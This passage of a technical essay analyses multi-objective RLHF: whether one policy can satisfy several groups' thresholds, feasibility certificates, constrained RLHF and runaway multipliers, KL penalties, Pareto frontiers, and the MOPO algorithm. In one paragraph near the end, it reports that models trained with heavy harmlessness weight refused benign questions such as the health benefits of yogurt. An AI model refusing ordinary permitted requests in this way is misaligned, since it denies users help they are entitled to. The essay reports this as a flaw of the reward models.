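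The condition is a special case of a 1956 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about repeated games in which each round's payoff is a vector instead of a single number. A set is approachable if a player can force the average payoff towards it whatever the opponent does. Under the theorem, as stated in *Blackwell Online Learning for Markov Decision Processes* (2020), a closed convex set is approachable if and only if every half-space (everything on one side of a line or plane) that contains it is approachable. Consensus in RLHF has no opponent, since the prompts come from a fixed distribution. Approaching a half-space then means finding a policy whose vector lies in it or arbitrarily close to it, and Blackwell's condition becomes the inequality above.

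Paxton (2026) warns in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* that the theorem's guarantee does not fully hold for deployed systems, because it assumes a convex target and exact best responses. The groups' target sets are convex, but the neural networks that developers train as policies only approximate the best response.

A method can look for a consensus policy without assuming that one exists. *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL* (Yu, Tian and colleagues, 2021), which Xiong and Singh build on, proves guarantees that hold even when Blackwell's condition fails.

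In the lock example, the exponents don't change the highest common threshold. A power mean with $p \le 1$ never exceeds the weighted average, so no choice of exponents can raise the threshold above 0.6. Always giving C scores 0.6 on both objectives, and therefore 0.6 for each group at any exponent. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy's vector also has two equal entries, so the threshold stays at 0.545.

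### How few groups a deadlock needs

When a developer serves 50 groups and there are few objectives, Eduard Helly's theorem on convex sets, published in 1923, rules out a deadlock that appears only when all 50 demands are combined. By the theorem, given a finite collection of more than $m$ convex sets in $m$-dimensional space, if every $m+1$ of them share a point, then all of them do.

The attainable reward vectors that satisfy a given group form a convex set, because this set is the intersection of the attainable set and that group's target set. A vector in all of these sets satisfies every group. So if no policy satisfies every group, some collection of at most $m+1$ groups cannot be satisfied together.

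Suppose that a group that accepts a policy also accepts any policy that scores higher on some objectives and no lower on the rest. Then, with $m$ objectives, one policy can satisfy all the groups if every $m$ of them can be satisfied together. With two objectives, the Pareto frontier is a curve, and each group accepts one unbroken stretch of it. If every two stretches overlap, no stretch ends before another begins, so the rightmost left end lies in all of them. Therefore, if no policy satisfies all of 50 groups on helpfulness and harmlessness, there must be two groups that can't be satisfied together, or one whose demand is unreachable on its own. Checking the 1,225 pairs would find the problem in either case.

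For more objectives and $p = 1$, the best score of any certificate $\lambda$ depends only on the averaged weights $\bar\alpha$. The mixture with the highest averaged threshold among those with the same $\bar\alpha$ is therefore also a certificate. Finding it is a linear programme with $m$ equations, one for each entry of $\bar\alpha$, so it has an optimal solution with at most $m$ non-zero entries. The groups with non-zero entries in that solution are in deadlock among themselves. The same result holds for curved target sets, because each is an intersection of half-spaces.

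If some groups want less of an objective, the limit can return to $m+1$. For example, the two groups from earlier with opposite demands on verbosity form a deadlock over a single objective, although a policy could satisfy either group alone.

A designer can use the certificate to find a few groups whose thresholds can't all be met at once. To resolve the conflict, the designer has to relax at least one of those thresholds or improve the model's responses. This may expose another conflict among different groups. The maximum number of groups in a conflict depends on how the designer defines the objectives. If men and women score five qualities differently, those qualities become ten objectives, and a conflict could involve as many as ten groups.

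### What constrained RLHF assumes

In constrained RLHF, a closely related problem, researchers maximise one reward, typically helpfulness, while keeping average scores on others, typically safety, above a minimum. Huang and colleagues require the trained model to beat the reference model by a chosen margin on each safety property. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, maximise a target population's reward while guaranteeing a protected group a minimum.

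Both analyses assume Slater's condition, which requires that some policy strictly exceed every threshold. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) also make this assumption, which they call standard, in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. In the lock example without a penalty, the condition holds when both thresholds are 0.5, since C exceeds each by 0.1. It fails when both are 0.7. It also fails when both are 0.6, because C meets both thresholds but no policy exceeds both.

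The assumption lets researchers move the constraints into the objective. Each constraint gets a non-negative multiplier, and the policy maximises the main reward plus each multiplier times the surplus over its constraint's threshold. Under Slater's condition, some finite multipliers lead to the best permitted policy. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that this reformulation has the same optimal value as the original problem even in general reinforcement learning, where the problem isn't convex in the policy. Their proof relies on the fact that, for any mixture of two policies, there is a single policy with the same long-run behaviour.

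Latham and Moharrami also explain how to check Slater's condition from data. For each prompt, they take the response with the highest estimated reward for the protected group. They then average those rewards and subtract an allowance for estimation error. If the result exceeds the threshold, Slater's condition holds with high probability. When the cautious version of their algorithm can't certify a policy that meets the threshold by a margin, it stops and reports this instead of returning a model. This doesn't prove that the requirement is impossible to meet, since the estimates may be too rough.

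Their check works because there is only one protected group. With several, each group could pass the check on its own even if no single policy met every group's threshold. In the lock example with thresholds of 0.7, response A exceeds group 1's threshold by 0.1, and response B exceeds group 2's by the same amount. Latham and Moharrami's extension to several constraints therefore assumes that one policy exceeds all the thresholds at once, and the mixture test can show whether such a policy exists.

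Experimenters often avoid the question of whether one policy can meet every requirement by choosing thresholds they know are reachable. Latham and Moharrami used about 74,000 training comparisons from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, with two candidate responses per prompt. They maximised safety while requiring estimated helpfulness to be at least 70% of the way from the reference policy's level to the highest level those candidates allowed. The trained policy fell 0.0006 short of this requirement on the training data but met it on the test data. In a simulated Mars rover task, Miryoosefi and colleagues set the minimum reward slightly below what an earlier method had achieved.

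Groups of people may not choose such convenient numbers. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) bases its thresholds on what judges find acceptable. In its test, a reward model scored responses on a scale from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged over 90% of those scoring at least −12 to be harmless. Asking people what is good enough makes a threshold more meaningful, but a single policy might not be able to meet several thresholds set this way.

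Constrained RLHF also treats the KL penalty differently. Huang and colleagues, like Latham and Moharrami, subtract the penalty from the main reward and leave it out of the constraints. Xiong and Singh subtract it from every group's entry in $S(\pi)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the uniform reference model, thresholds of 0.58 cannot be met under the consensus objective, where the highest common threshold is 0.545, but they can be met as constraints on the plain rewards, because always giving C yields 0.6.

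The version without the penalty seems to measure people's satisfaction better, since they see a model's answers, not its distance from an earlier model. But a score of 0.6 is weaker evidence of satisfaction if the policy reached it by drifting to responses that the reward models overrate.

### Runaway multipliers

Training methods for constrained RLHF usually adjust the multipliers after each policy update. A multiplier rises in proportion to the shortfall on its constraint or falls in proportion to the surplus, but never goes below zero. *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2024) shows that when no policy meets all the constraints, the multipliers of the infeasible ones go to infinity.

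The certificate shows why. Suppose a mixture's best score is 0.1 below its averaged threshold. If the multipliers are $t$ times the mixture's entries, the constraint terms sum to at most $-0.1t$ under any policy. The procedure chooses multipliers to minimize the best achievable total, so it can always lower that total by increasing $t$.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and both groups in the lock example demand an average reward of 0.7. As the multipliers grow, the policy gives C almost every time, and each group's average reward stays 0.1 below that target. With a step size of 1, each multiplier rises by about 0.1 per update and reaches roughly 100 after a thousand updates.

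By then the main reward and the KL penalty have little effect. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one scores 0.01 higher for both groups, training makes that one $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, times as probable as the other. If the extra 0.01 comes from an error in a reward model, training will amplify the error. A demand that no policy can meet can therefore leave some people dissatisfied and also effectively disable the penalty that kept the model close to the reference model.

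At thresholds of exactly 0.6, the multipliers also grow forever, even though C meets both demands. For any finite multipliers, the best policy gives A and B some probability, so each group gets slightly less than 0.6. As the multipliers grow, this shortfall shrinks towards zero and their growth slows. This is consistent with Latham and Moharrami's bound, which says the best multiplier is at most the loss in the main objective from switching to a policy with slack, divided by the amount of slack. If that loss is 1, a slack of 0.1 limits the multiplier to 10, while a slack of 0.001 allows up to 1,000.

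Some methods prevent the multiplier from growing without limit, but they can also hide the cause of that growth. Latham and Moharrami capped the multiplier at 100 in their experiment. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a penalty that applies only while the expected cost exceeds its limit. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, which chooses each word under constraints instead of retraining the model, estimates the multipliers with a one-step approximation that normally gives finite values. Because these methods keep the values finite, a developer who uses one should check the constraint scores directly or run the feasibility test first.

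### What brings more demands within reach

If the test fails, the designer can try to enlarge the attainable set before asking any group to accept less. That set depends jointly on the KL penalty and the reference model. The table shows the highest common threshold in the lock example for three reference models, each splitting the remaining probability equally between A and B.

| Reference probability of C | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 1$ |
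|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.600 | 0.598 | 0.586 | 0.581 |
| 0.33 | 0.600 | 0.589 | 0.545 | 0.534 |
| 0.01 | 0.600 | 0.554 | 0.502 | 0.501 |

Lowering $\beta$ never shrinks the attainable set, because it reduces the penalty on every policy. The gain is largest when the reference model rarely gives the response that both groups could accept, but it is also least reliable in that case, because the policy has to move furthest from the reference model.

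Improving the reference model has a similar effect without weakening the penalty. If the reference model gives some kind of response with total probability $q$, a policy that always gives that kind of response incurs a penalty of at least $\beta\log(1/q)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $q$ equal to one in a million, the penalty is at least about 1.4, more than the entire range of rewards in the example. A developer could first fine-tune the reference model on answers like C, which explain and redirect, so that they are no longer rare. But the penalty would then measure distance from the new model, and if that model is worse in ways that the rewards don't capture, the penalty will keep the policy close to a model with those faults.

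The minimax argument also assumes that policies can randomise. Suppose the model can only answer the lock question with A or B. A coin toss between them is worth 0.5 to each group, but always giving the same answer leaves one group with 0.2. If coin tosses were forbidden, the test would still report 0.5, because averaging the groups' demands doesn't account for that restriction. When the class of policies is restricted, a certificate of failure is still valid, but a pass no longer guarantees that a common policy exists.

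Neural networks are also a restricted class of policies. Paternain and colleagues show that this restriction lowers reward only slightly if the network can closely imitate every policy. In the one-step setting of RLHF with rewards between 0 and 1, a network whose response probabilities differ from the ideal policy's by a total of at most 0.02 on each prompt loses at most 0.01 of expected reward. Li and colleagues caution that the networks people train in practice may be unable to match the ideal distribution. Miryoosefi and colleagues restore the ability to randomise by drawing one of several trained policies at the start of each episode. For a chatbot, this would mean keeping several models and choosing one at random for each conversation.

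A training run that fails to reach the thresholds is weaker evidence of infeasibility than a certificate. Miryoosefi and colleagues declare a problem "empirically infeasible" when their learning algorithm runs for too long without finding a good enough policy for some direction. They call it actually infeasible only when no policy could have reached the required reward. If the mixture test passes and training still falls short, the more likely causes are the network, the optimiser or the reward estimates, so lowering a group's threshold would be premature.

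## What conflicting weight vectors do to the Pareto frontier

The attainable set depends on the available responses, the reference model and $\beta$. The groups' weights don't affect it, so the Pareto frontier for helpfulness and harmlessness is the same whether or not the groups agree. The weights determine which point on the frontier each group prefers.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the geometry in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. A weight vector fixes the slope of a straight line, or of a plane if there are more than two objectives. If the line moves outwards across the attainable set, the last point it touches has the highest weighted score, and the weight vector is called a supporting direction of that point. In the lock example with $\beta = 0$, the supporting directions of C (the explanation with a locksmith) are all the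 weight vectors with a helpfulness weight from 0.4 to 0.6. A point partway along the edge from A to C has only one, (0.6, 0.4), which is also a supporting direction of every other point on that edge.

In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean as an instruction. In the lock example, those weights give A, C and every mixture of the two the same score of 0.6, so they don't determine whether the model should give full instructions. Agnihotri and colleagues use thresholds instead, as in constrained RLHF. Maximising helpfulness with a minimum of 0.3 for harmlessness selects the coin toss between A and C, which no weight vector can single out.

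### The group frontier

We can see what the groups still disagree about by replacing each policy's reward vector with a list of the groups' scores. For groups with $p = 1$, the score is $u_n(\pi) = \alpha^{(n)}\cdot S(\pi)$. A policy is on the group frontier if no other policy is better for one group without being worse for another.

Suppose $\pi$ is on the group frontier. By the same convexity argument as for the Pareto frontier, $\pi$ maximises some weighted sum of the groups' scores, with non-negative weights $\lambda_n$ that sum to one:

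$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n u_n(\pi) \;=\; \Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lambda_n\alpha^{(n)}\Big)\cdot S(\pi) \;=\; \bar\alpha(\lambda)\cdot S(\pi).$$

This makes $\pi$ a favourite of the imaginary group from the feasibility test, whose weights are an average of the real groups' weights. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the groups' weight vectors. If every objective matters to at least one group, the group frontier is the part of the Pareto frontier with supporting directions in this hull. If all groups have the same weights, the hull is a single vector and the group frontier is their shared favourite, apart from ties. As the weights move apart, the hull grows and the group frontier can cover more of the Pareto frontier.

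As with weights on objectives, the converse can fail when some $\lambda_n$ is zero, because it may then be possible to improve a maximiser for group $n$ without making any other group worse off. *"Near" Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (2020) shows that a point in a closed convex set is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximises one weighted sum, then a second among the points that tie on the first, and so on. For flat-sided sets, one sum with all weights positive is enough. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) proves this classical fact and uses a disk of radius 1 to show why flat sides matter. The point (1, 0) on the disk is Pareto optimal, but it maximises a weighted sum only when the second objective has zero weight.

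A general theorem covers the change from objectives to group scores. In *Representing the Non-dominated Set of Multi-objective Optimization Problems with Polyhedral Ordering Cones*, Weuste and Stiglmayr (2026) study problems in which one outcome beats another if it scores better on a chosen list of weighted sums. Multiplying every outcome by the matrix of weights turns such a problem into an ordinary Pareto problem. The two problems have the same solutions if the matrix has full column rank, meaning that different reward vectors always produce different lists of scores. Two groups that both have weights (0.6, 0.4) fail this condition because both groups give A and C the same score.

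*Vector Optimization with Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Ararat and Tekin, 2021) uses two mirrored weight vectors, as the lock example does, but for one practitioner who is unsure of the right weights. Its example has four invented radiotherapy plans, each scored on effect against the tumour and on damage to healthy tissue (as a negative number). The plans score (0.8, −0.3), (0.9, −0.5), (0, 0) and (1, −1). All four are Pareto optimal, even though the third does nothing and the fourth destroys the surrounding tissue. If each objective must carry a weight of at least about 0.29, only the first two remain.

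The same calculation applies to two groups with weights of about (0.71, 0.29) and (0.29, 0.71). Both groups prefer the first plan to doing nothing, but the second prefers it by only 0.02. If the second group's weight on sparing tissue rose above 0.73, doing nothing would be on the group frontier again.

### Moving two groups apart

Group 1 has the weights $(a, 1-a)$ and group 2 has the weights $(1-a, a)$, with $a = 0.8$ in the original example. When $\beta = 0$, response A is worth $a$ to group 1 and $1-a$ to group 2, B is worth $1-a$ to group 1 and $a$ to group 2, and C is worth 0.6 to both.

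Both groups prefer C while $a$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the group frontier is C alone even though their weights differ. This is still true at $a = 0.6$, where group 1 is indifferent between A and C, because group 2 prefers C. Moving from A to C then helps group 2 without hurting group 1, and a maximiser with a zero $\lambda_n$ can miss this kind of improvement.

When $a$ is above 0.6, group 1 prefers A, group 2 prefers B, and each group's best score is $a$. The highest common threshold stays at 0.6, because an equal mixture of the groups has weights (0.5, 0.5) whatever $a$ is. So under any policy, at least one group scores at least $a - 0.6$ below its own best. This minimum loss is 0.2 in the original example and reaches 0.4 when each group cares about only one objective.

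In this example, the group frontier jumps from C alone to the entire Pareto frontier as soon as $a$ passes 0.6. Some of the new options hurt one group more than they help the other. At $a = 0.61$, if we switch from C to A, group 1 gains 0.01 and group 2 loses 0.21. At $a = 0.8$, group 1 gains 0.2 and group 2 loses 0.4. An option is on the group frontier whenever no alternative would help one group without hurting the other, so being on the frontier is little evidence that an option is a sensible compromise.

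If C is removed, a policy that gives A with probability $x$ is worth $xa + (1-x)(1-a)$ to group 1 and $x(1-a) + (1-x)a$ to group 2. These values always sum to 1, so any gain for one group is an equal loss for the other. The highest score that both groups can reach is 0.5. Groups with $a = 0.55$, which agreed completely when C was available, now have opposite preferences, although little is at stake because their scores can only range from 0.45 to 0.55.

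A better C would have the opposite effect. If it scored 0.9 on both objectives, the groups would agree until $a$ reached 0.9. So a survey that measures only the distance between people's weights can't determine how much they will disagree about a model.

### What the KL penalty changes

When $\beta = 0$, the frontier has a kink at C, or is a straight line if C is removed. When $\beta$ is positive, the frontier is usually a smooth curve. The table shows the unavoidable loss in each case, which is a group's own best score minus the highest common threshold. The reference model in the middle column gives the three responses equal probability.

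| $a$ | A, B and C, $\beta = 0$ (kinked) | A, B and C, $\beta = 0.1$ (smooth) | A and B only, $\beta = 0$ (straight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.078 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.158 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.347 | 0.50 |

On the smooth frontier, any difference in weights causes some loss, but a small difference causes very little. Moving $a$ from 0.55 to 0.60 doubles its distance from 0.5 and roughly quadruples the loss. The group frontier now also lengthens gradually as $a$ increases. At $a = 0.55$ it runs from the reward vector (0.64, 0.44) to (0.44, 0.64), and at $a = 0.8$ it runs from (0.88, 0.00) to (0.00, 0.88).

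The smoothness comes from the closed form for the best policy, which for a group with weights $\alpha$ and $p = 1$ is

$$\pi_\alpha(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\alpha\cdot r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

On each prompt, the ratio of one group's best policy to another's is a constant times $\exp\big((\alpha-\alpha')\cdot r(x,y)/\beta\big)$, because the reference model cancels. Two groups therefore share an optimum only if, on each prompt, their weighted rewards differ by the same amount for every response the reference model can give. In the lock example, the difference is $2a-1$ for A, zero for C and $1-2a$ for B, so the groups share an optimum only at $a = 0.5$. At $a = 0.55$, both groups still rank C first, but group 1's best policy gives A 33% of the time and B 12%, while group 2's gives A 12% and B 33%.

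The optima can differ even when the groups rank every response the same way. Suppose someone asks for a cake recipe and all the responses are equally harmless, so both groups prefer the most helpful one. If one recipe is 0.5 more helpful than another and $\beta$ is 0.1, group 1's best policy (at $a = 0.8$) raises the odds of the better recipe by a factor of $e^4$, about 55. Group 2 puts a weight of only 0.2 on helpfulness, so the same improvement justifies less movement away from the reference model, and its best policy raises the odds by a factor of $e$, about 2.7.

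Exact agreement is therefore rare, and a designer who required it would nearly always report a conflict. Setting a threshold score for each group is more useful. At $a = 0.55$ and $\beta = 0.1$, one policy scores within 0.005 of each group's best, so it satisfies both groups if each threshold is at least 0.005 below that group's best score.

When the weights are far apart, training for one group can hurt the other badly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that if two weightings have different top responses and the penalty is small, a policy trained on one is strictly worse under the other than that weighting's own best policy. In the lock example, with $a = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$, group 1's best policy is worth 0.18 to group 2, compared with 0.70 for group 2's own best policy and 0.53 for the reference model, which has had no RLHF.

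A stronger penalty makes the conflict look smaller. At $\beta = 1$ and $a = 0.8$, the unavoidable loss is only 0.03, but neither group can get more than 0.56 from any policy. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) treat each recorded comparison as a separate objective and define conflict relative to the regularisation used. They call two comparisons contradictory under a given form of regularisation if a policy that satisfies both is less likely than one that satisfies either. With no regularisation, satisfying more comparisons makes a policy more likely, so a contradiction appears only when the regularisation penalty for satisfying both is too large. They also prove that, if the comparisons contain no noise, each group's optimal policy is Pareto optimal on all groups' comparisons combined.

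The penalty helps models that take the weights as an input, because without it a tiny change in weights near 0.6 switches the best response from C to A. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) uses KL-regularised updates to train one policy for all weights. In the exact version of the algorithm, which stores a separate probability for each action instead of using a neural network, the policy changes continuously with the weights after any finite number of updates.

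### Groups in between

Suppose a third group has weights (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the other two, and all three have $p = 1$ and the same threshold $c$. The third group's score is the average of the other two groups' scores, so it is at least $c$ whenever both of theirs are. Similarly, any group whose weights lie in the convex hull of the others' weights adds no constraint and leaves the group frontier unchanged. With two objectives, a designer serving fifty such groups needs to check only the two with the most extreme weights. With three objectives, the convex hull is a polygon, and the designer needs to check the groups at its corners, of which there may be many.

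This depends on the groups having equal thresholds. If the two outer groups demand 0.5 and the middle group demands 0.65, C satisfies the outer groups, but no policy gives the middle group more than 0.6. A moderate group can therefore cause a deadlock through a high threshold, though not through its weights.

The result also holds for exponents below 1 if all the groups share the same exponent. For a fixed reward vector, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^p$ is linear in the weights, so the middle group's power mean always lies between those of the outer groups. The result can fail when the exponents differ. The coin toss between A and C is worth 0.70 and 0.40 to the original two groups with $p = 1$, but 0.30 to a middle group with $p = -\infty$. It therefore meets a common threshold of 0.4 for the outer groups but not for the middle group.

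### Exponents below 1

At $p = -\infty$ the weights drop out, so groups can't disagree over them. Higher exponents soften the disagreement without removing it. At a reward vector $(z_1, z_2)$, a group is willing to give up

$$\frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_2}\left(\frac{z_2}{z_1}\right)^{1-p}$$

units of the second objective for a small gain in the first, per unit gained. At $p = 1$, group 1 in the original example always accepts a loss of up to 4 units of harmlessness for each unit of helpfulness. Between C and A, the frontier charges only 1.5, so group 1 goes all the way to A. With a lower exponent, the group becomes less willing to give up harmlessness as harmlessness gets scarcer, and it stops sooner.

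| Exponent $p$ | Group 1's favourite reward vector | Its score | Unavoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0 | (0.80, 0.30) | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| −1 | (0.71, 0.43) | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| −∞ | (0.60, 0.60) | 0.60 | 0 |

Group 2's favourites are the mirror images, and the group frontier runs between the two groups' favourites, so it gets shorter as $p$ falls. But lowering $p$ doesn't widen the range of weights for which both groups choose C. When the two entries are equal, the bracket in the formula is 1, and the group's willingness to trade is $\alpha_1/\alpha_2$ at any finite exponent. Group 1 favours C only while the group's helpfulness weight is at most 0.6, as at $p = 1$.

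How much a low exponent reduces the conflict also depends on the zero point of the reward scale, which preference comparisons can't determine. If we add 1 to every reward in the lock example, group 1's favourite at $p = 0$ is A again. A's rewards are now 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 0, so A no longer counts as a total failure on harmlessness. A designer who picks a low exponent and finds that the groups nearly agree should check whether the result holds with a different zero point.

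### Changing the weights or mixing the policies

Suppose a developer has one policy trained only for helpfulness and another trained only for harmlessness. The developer could choose between them at random for each conversation, which averages their response probabilities, or find the best policy for a weight vector that gives some weight to both goals. These two methods can give very different results, even when both seem to weight the goals equally.

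With $p = 1$ and a positive $\beta$, the second option has a simple formula, which Xiong and Singh take from earlier work. If $\pi_i$ is the best policy for objective $i$ alone, the best policy for the weights $\alpha$ is

$$\pi_\alpha(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_{i=1}^{m} \pi_i(y\mid x)^{\alpha_i}.$$

This multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them. A response does well in the product only if no policy with a sizeable weight makes it very unlikely.

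In the lock example with $\beta = 0.1$, the helpfulness policy produces A 98% of the time and C about 2%. The harmlessness policy produces B 98% of the time and C about 2%. Choosing between them at random still produces C only about 2% of the time and is worth 0.469 to each group. The formula with equal weights gives a policy that produces C 58% of the time and is worth 0.545 to each group. It favours C because the helpfulness and harmlessness policies each give C a much higher probability than they give the other's most likely response.

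Random mixing does help on the straight parts of a frontier. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) notes that when policies can randomise, those that are best for some weight vector are enough to construct every Pareto-optimal policy. The survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) defines a convex coverage set as one that contains a best policy for every weight vector, and recommends starting from it to find compromises between agents with linear preferences. With $\beta = 0$, the three policies that always give A, always give B and always give C form such a set, and a graph of the best weighted score against the helpfulness weight has one straight piece for each response. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that in reinforcement learning the best weighted score is convex and piecewise linear in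 the weights. With a KL penalty, the pieces merge into a curve, and a complete coverage set usually needs infinitely many policies.

Lu and colleagues argue that fixed weights are not enough for language models, because a weighted sum can't reach the parts of a frontier that curve inwards and the map from a model's parameters to its objectives is highly non-convex. Their methods adjust the weights during training instead. They are right about weighted sums, but a non-convex map doesn't imply that the frontier curves inwards. The frontier's shape depends on the set of reward vectors that the model can produce, and this set is close to convex if the network can imitate mixtures of policies well.

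Lu and colleagues' experiments show that changing the weights during training can help. In one comparison on maths problems, this raised accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% and shortened responses from 701 to 619 tokens. In another, with equal starting weights, accuracy fell slightly. They also found that models learn some objectives faster than others. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that a weighted loss may miss updates that would improve every objective. Either problem could explain the gains even if the frontier does not curve inward.

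### Frontiers measured under many weights

Researchers usually measure a frontier by training or steering a model with many weight vectors and plotting the average rewards. *Which Preferences to Train On?* puts the weights in the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and trains one model to follow them. Training concentrates on the weights the model currently serves worst. The evaluation used eleven weight vectors for two objectives and thirteen for three.

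In one prompt, the user asked which animals they could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed animals. With equal weights, it also advised checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused. On harmlessness and helpfulness in the BeaverTails dataset, the lowest weighted score across the weight vectors was 0.76, against 0.41 for the best of the four other methods compared. A low score at some weights can therefore come from the training method, even when a better trade-off is available.

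Evenly spaced weights don't give evenly spaced points on the frontier. In the lock example with $\beta = 0$, the eleven weights would yield B four times, C once and A four times, with ties at 0.4 and 0.6. Gaps in a plot of these points would be features of the frontier, not signs of a failed experiment.

The same paper measured how far its objectives conflict by checking how often two reward models ranked pairs of responses the same way. The responses came from a model that had not been optimised for either objective. The reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness agreed on 26% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. For summaries of Reddit posts, the reward models for quality and faithfulness to the post agreed on about 44%. With one choice of reward model for quality, the summarisation frontier collapsed to a single point, and even training a separate model for each weight vector spread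 it out only slightly.

The lock example suggests why. When two objectives rank responses in opposite orders, the responses lie along a downward-sloping line, like A and B. When the rankings are nearly independent, some responses score well on both objectives, like an improved C, so one response can suit almost any weights.

Some measured conflict comes from flawed reward models. In the experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused to answer questions about topics such as the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, but a different harmlessness model penalised them. Part of that frontier therefore shows a trade-off that people who care about harmlessness might not consider real.

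Lu and colleagues' baselines show that changing the weights can have little effect. With one training algorithm, the researchers lowered the weight on accuracy from 0.5 to 0.25 and raised the weights on brevity and clarity. Average accuracy went from 83.2% to 83.7%, and average length fell from 701 to 650 tokens. A frontier with a sharp kink would produce this result, but so could training that responds weakly to the weights.

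The frontier also depends on how people will use the model. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) varied the weight on helpfulness for a 7-billion-parameter model, with a target KL divergence of 0.1. It trained the model for use with best-of-four sampling, in which the model writes four responses and a reward model picks one. Its method pushed the frontier outwards compared with standard training when this sampling was used, but standard training did at least as well without it, because standard training optimises the weighted average reward directly.

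Researchers often reduce a measured frontier to one number, most commonly hypervolume, which is the area or volume between the frontier and a fixed bad outcome. *Beyond Compromise* reports several such numbers, including the spread of the points and how well the model follows the requested weights. Hypervolume rises with improvements anywhere on the frontier, including parts that no group's weights would lead to. If every group's helpfulness weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, a better version of A can raise the hypervolume without making any group better off. A developer who knows the groups learns more from the scores at those groups' own weights and from the highest common threshold.

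## Computing the consensus policy, and what was measured

A designer who wants consensus needs only one point on the frontier, the one closest to the reward vectors that every group accepts, but usually doesn't know which weights lead there. Xiong and Singh give an algorithm, MOPO, that starts with some weights and keeps correcting them. (The Multi-Objective Preference Optimization of Agnihotri and colleagues has the same abbreviation but is a different method.)

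### Why the goal needs breaking up

Ordinary RLHF needs a reward for each response. The distance from a policy's reward vector to the intersection of the target sets can't be computed from a single response, because it depends on the policy's average rewards. The same is true of any power mean with an exponent below 1.

In the lock example with $\beta = 0$, group 1's favourite policy under the geometric mean ($p = 0$) is the coin toss between A (full instructions) and C (an explanation and a locksmith). If a developer tried to find this policy by scoring each response with the geometric mean and training on that score, A and B would both score zero. Training would then lead to a policy that always gives C, which group 1 values less than the coin toss.

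A weighted sum doesn't have this problem, since the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. MOPO therefore replaces the curved goal with a series of weighted sums, each of which is an ordinary RLHF problem.

### One round of MOPO

The algorithm keeps a running average $\bar V_t$ of the reward vectors of the policies it has found so far. Each round has four steps:

1. Find $\Pi_t$, the vector in the intersection of the target sets that is closest to $\bar V_t$.
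2. Compute the gap $g_t = \Pi_t - \bar V_t$ and rescale its entries to sum to one. These are the new weights on the objectives.
3. Find the policy that maximises the weighted sum of the objectives under these weights, including the KL penalty.
4. Add that policy's reward vector to the running average, and start again.

Only the third step involves a language model. The first is a small convex problem with one unknown per objective, and the number of groups affects only the number of constraints. Every group accepts an increase in any objective, so the closest acceptable vector is never below the average on any objective, and the weights are therefore never negative.

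The table shows MOPO running on the lock example when both groups demand 0.7 and $\beta = 0$. MOPO starts from a policy trained only for helpfulness, which always gives A.

| Round | New policy | Running average | Closest acceptable vector | Distance | Next weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1.00, 0.00) | (1.15, 0.59) | 0.606 | (0.2, 0.8) |
| 2 | B | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.70, 0.70) | 0.283 | (0.5, 0.5) |
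| 3 | C | (0.53, 0.53) | (0.70, 0.70) | 0.236 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 7 | C | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.70, 0.70) | 0.182 | (0.5, 0.5) |

At the start, only group 2 is dissatisfied, so the new weights are group 2's own. The best response to them is B, which overshoots in the other direction. From then on, both groups fall short equally, the weights are equal, and every new policy gives C. The two early policies still count towards the average, but their share shrinks. The distance approaches 0.141, the smallest that any policy can achieve.

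This procedure is the Frank–Wolfe method, which minimises a smooth convex function by repeatedly solving a linear problem. Here the function is half the squared distance to the intersection, and its gradient at $\bar V_t$ is the negative of the gap. Blackwell's strategy for repeated games has the same structure. As Paxton states it, the player projects the average payoff onto the target set, then picks the action that does best against the remaining gap, whatever the opponent does. For RLHF, Paxton takes the Pareto frontier as the target set and lists non-convex targets as an open problem. MOPO avoids that problem because its target, the set of vectors that the groups accept, is convex.

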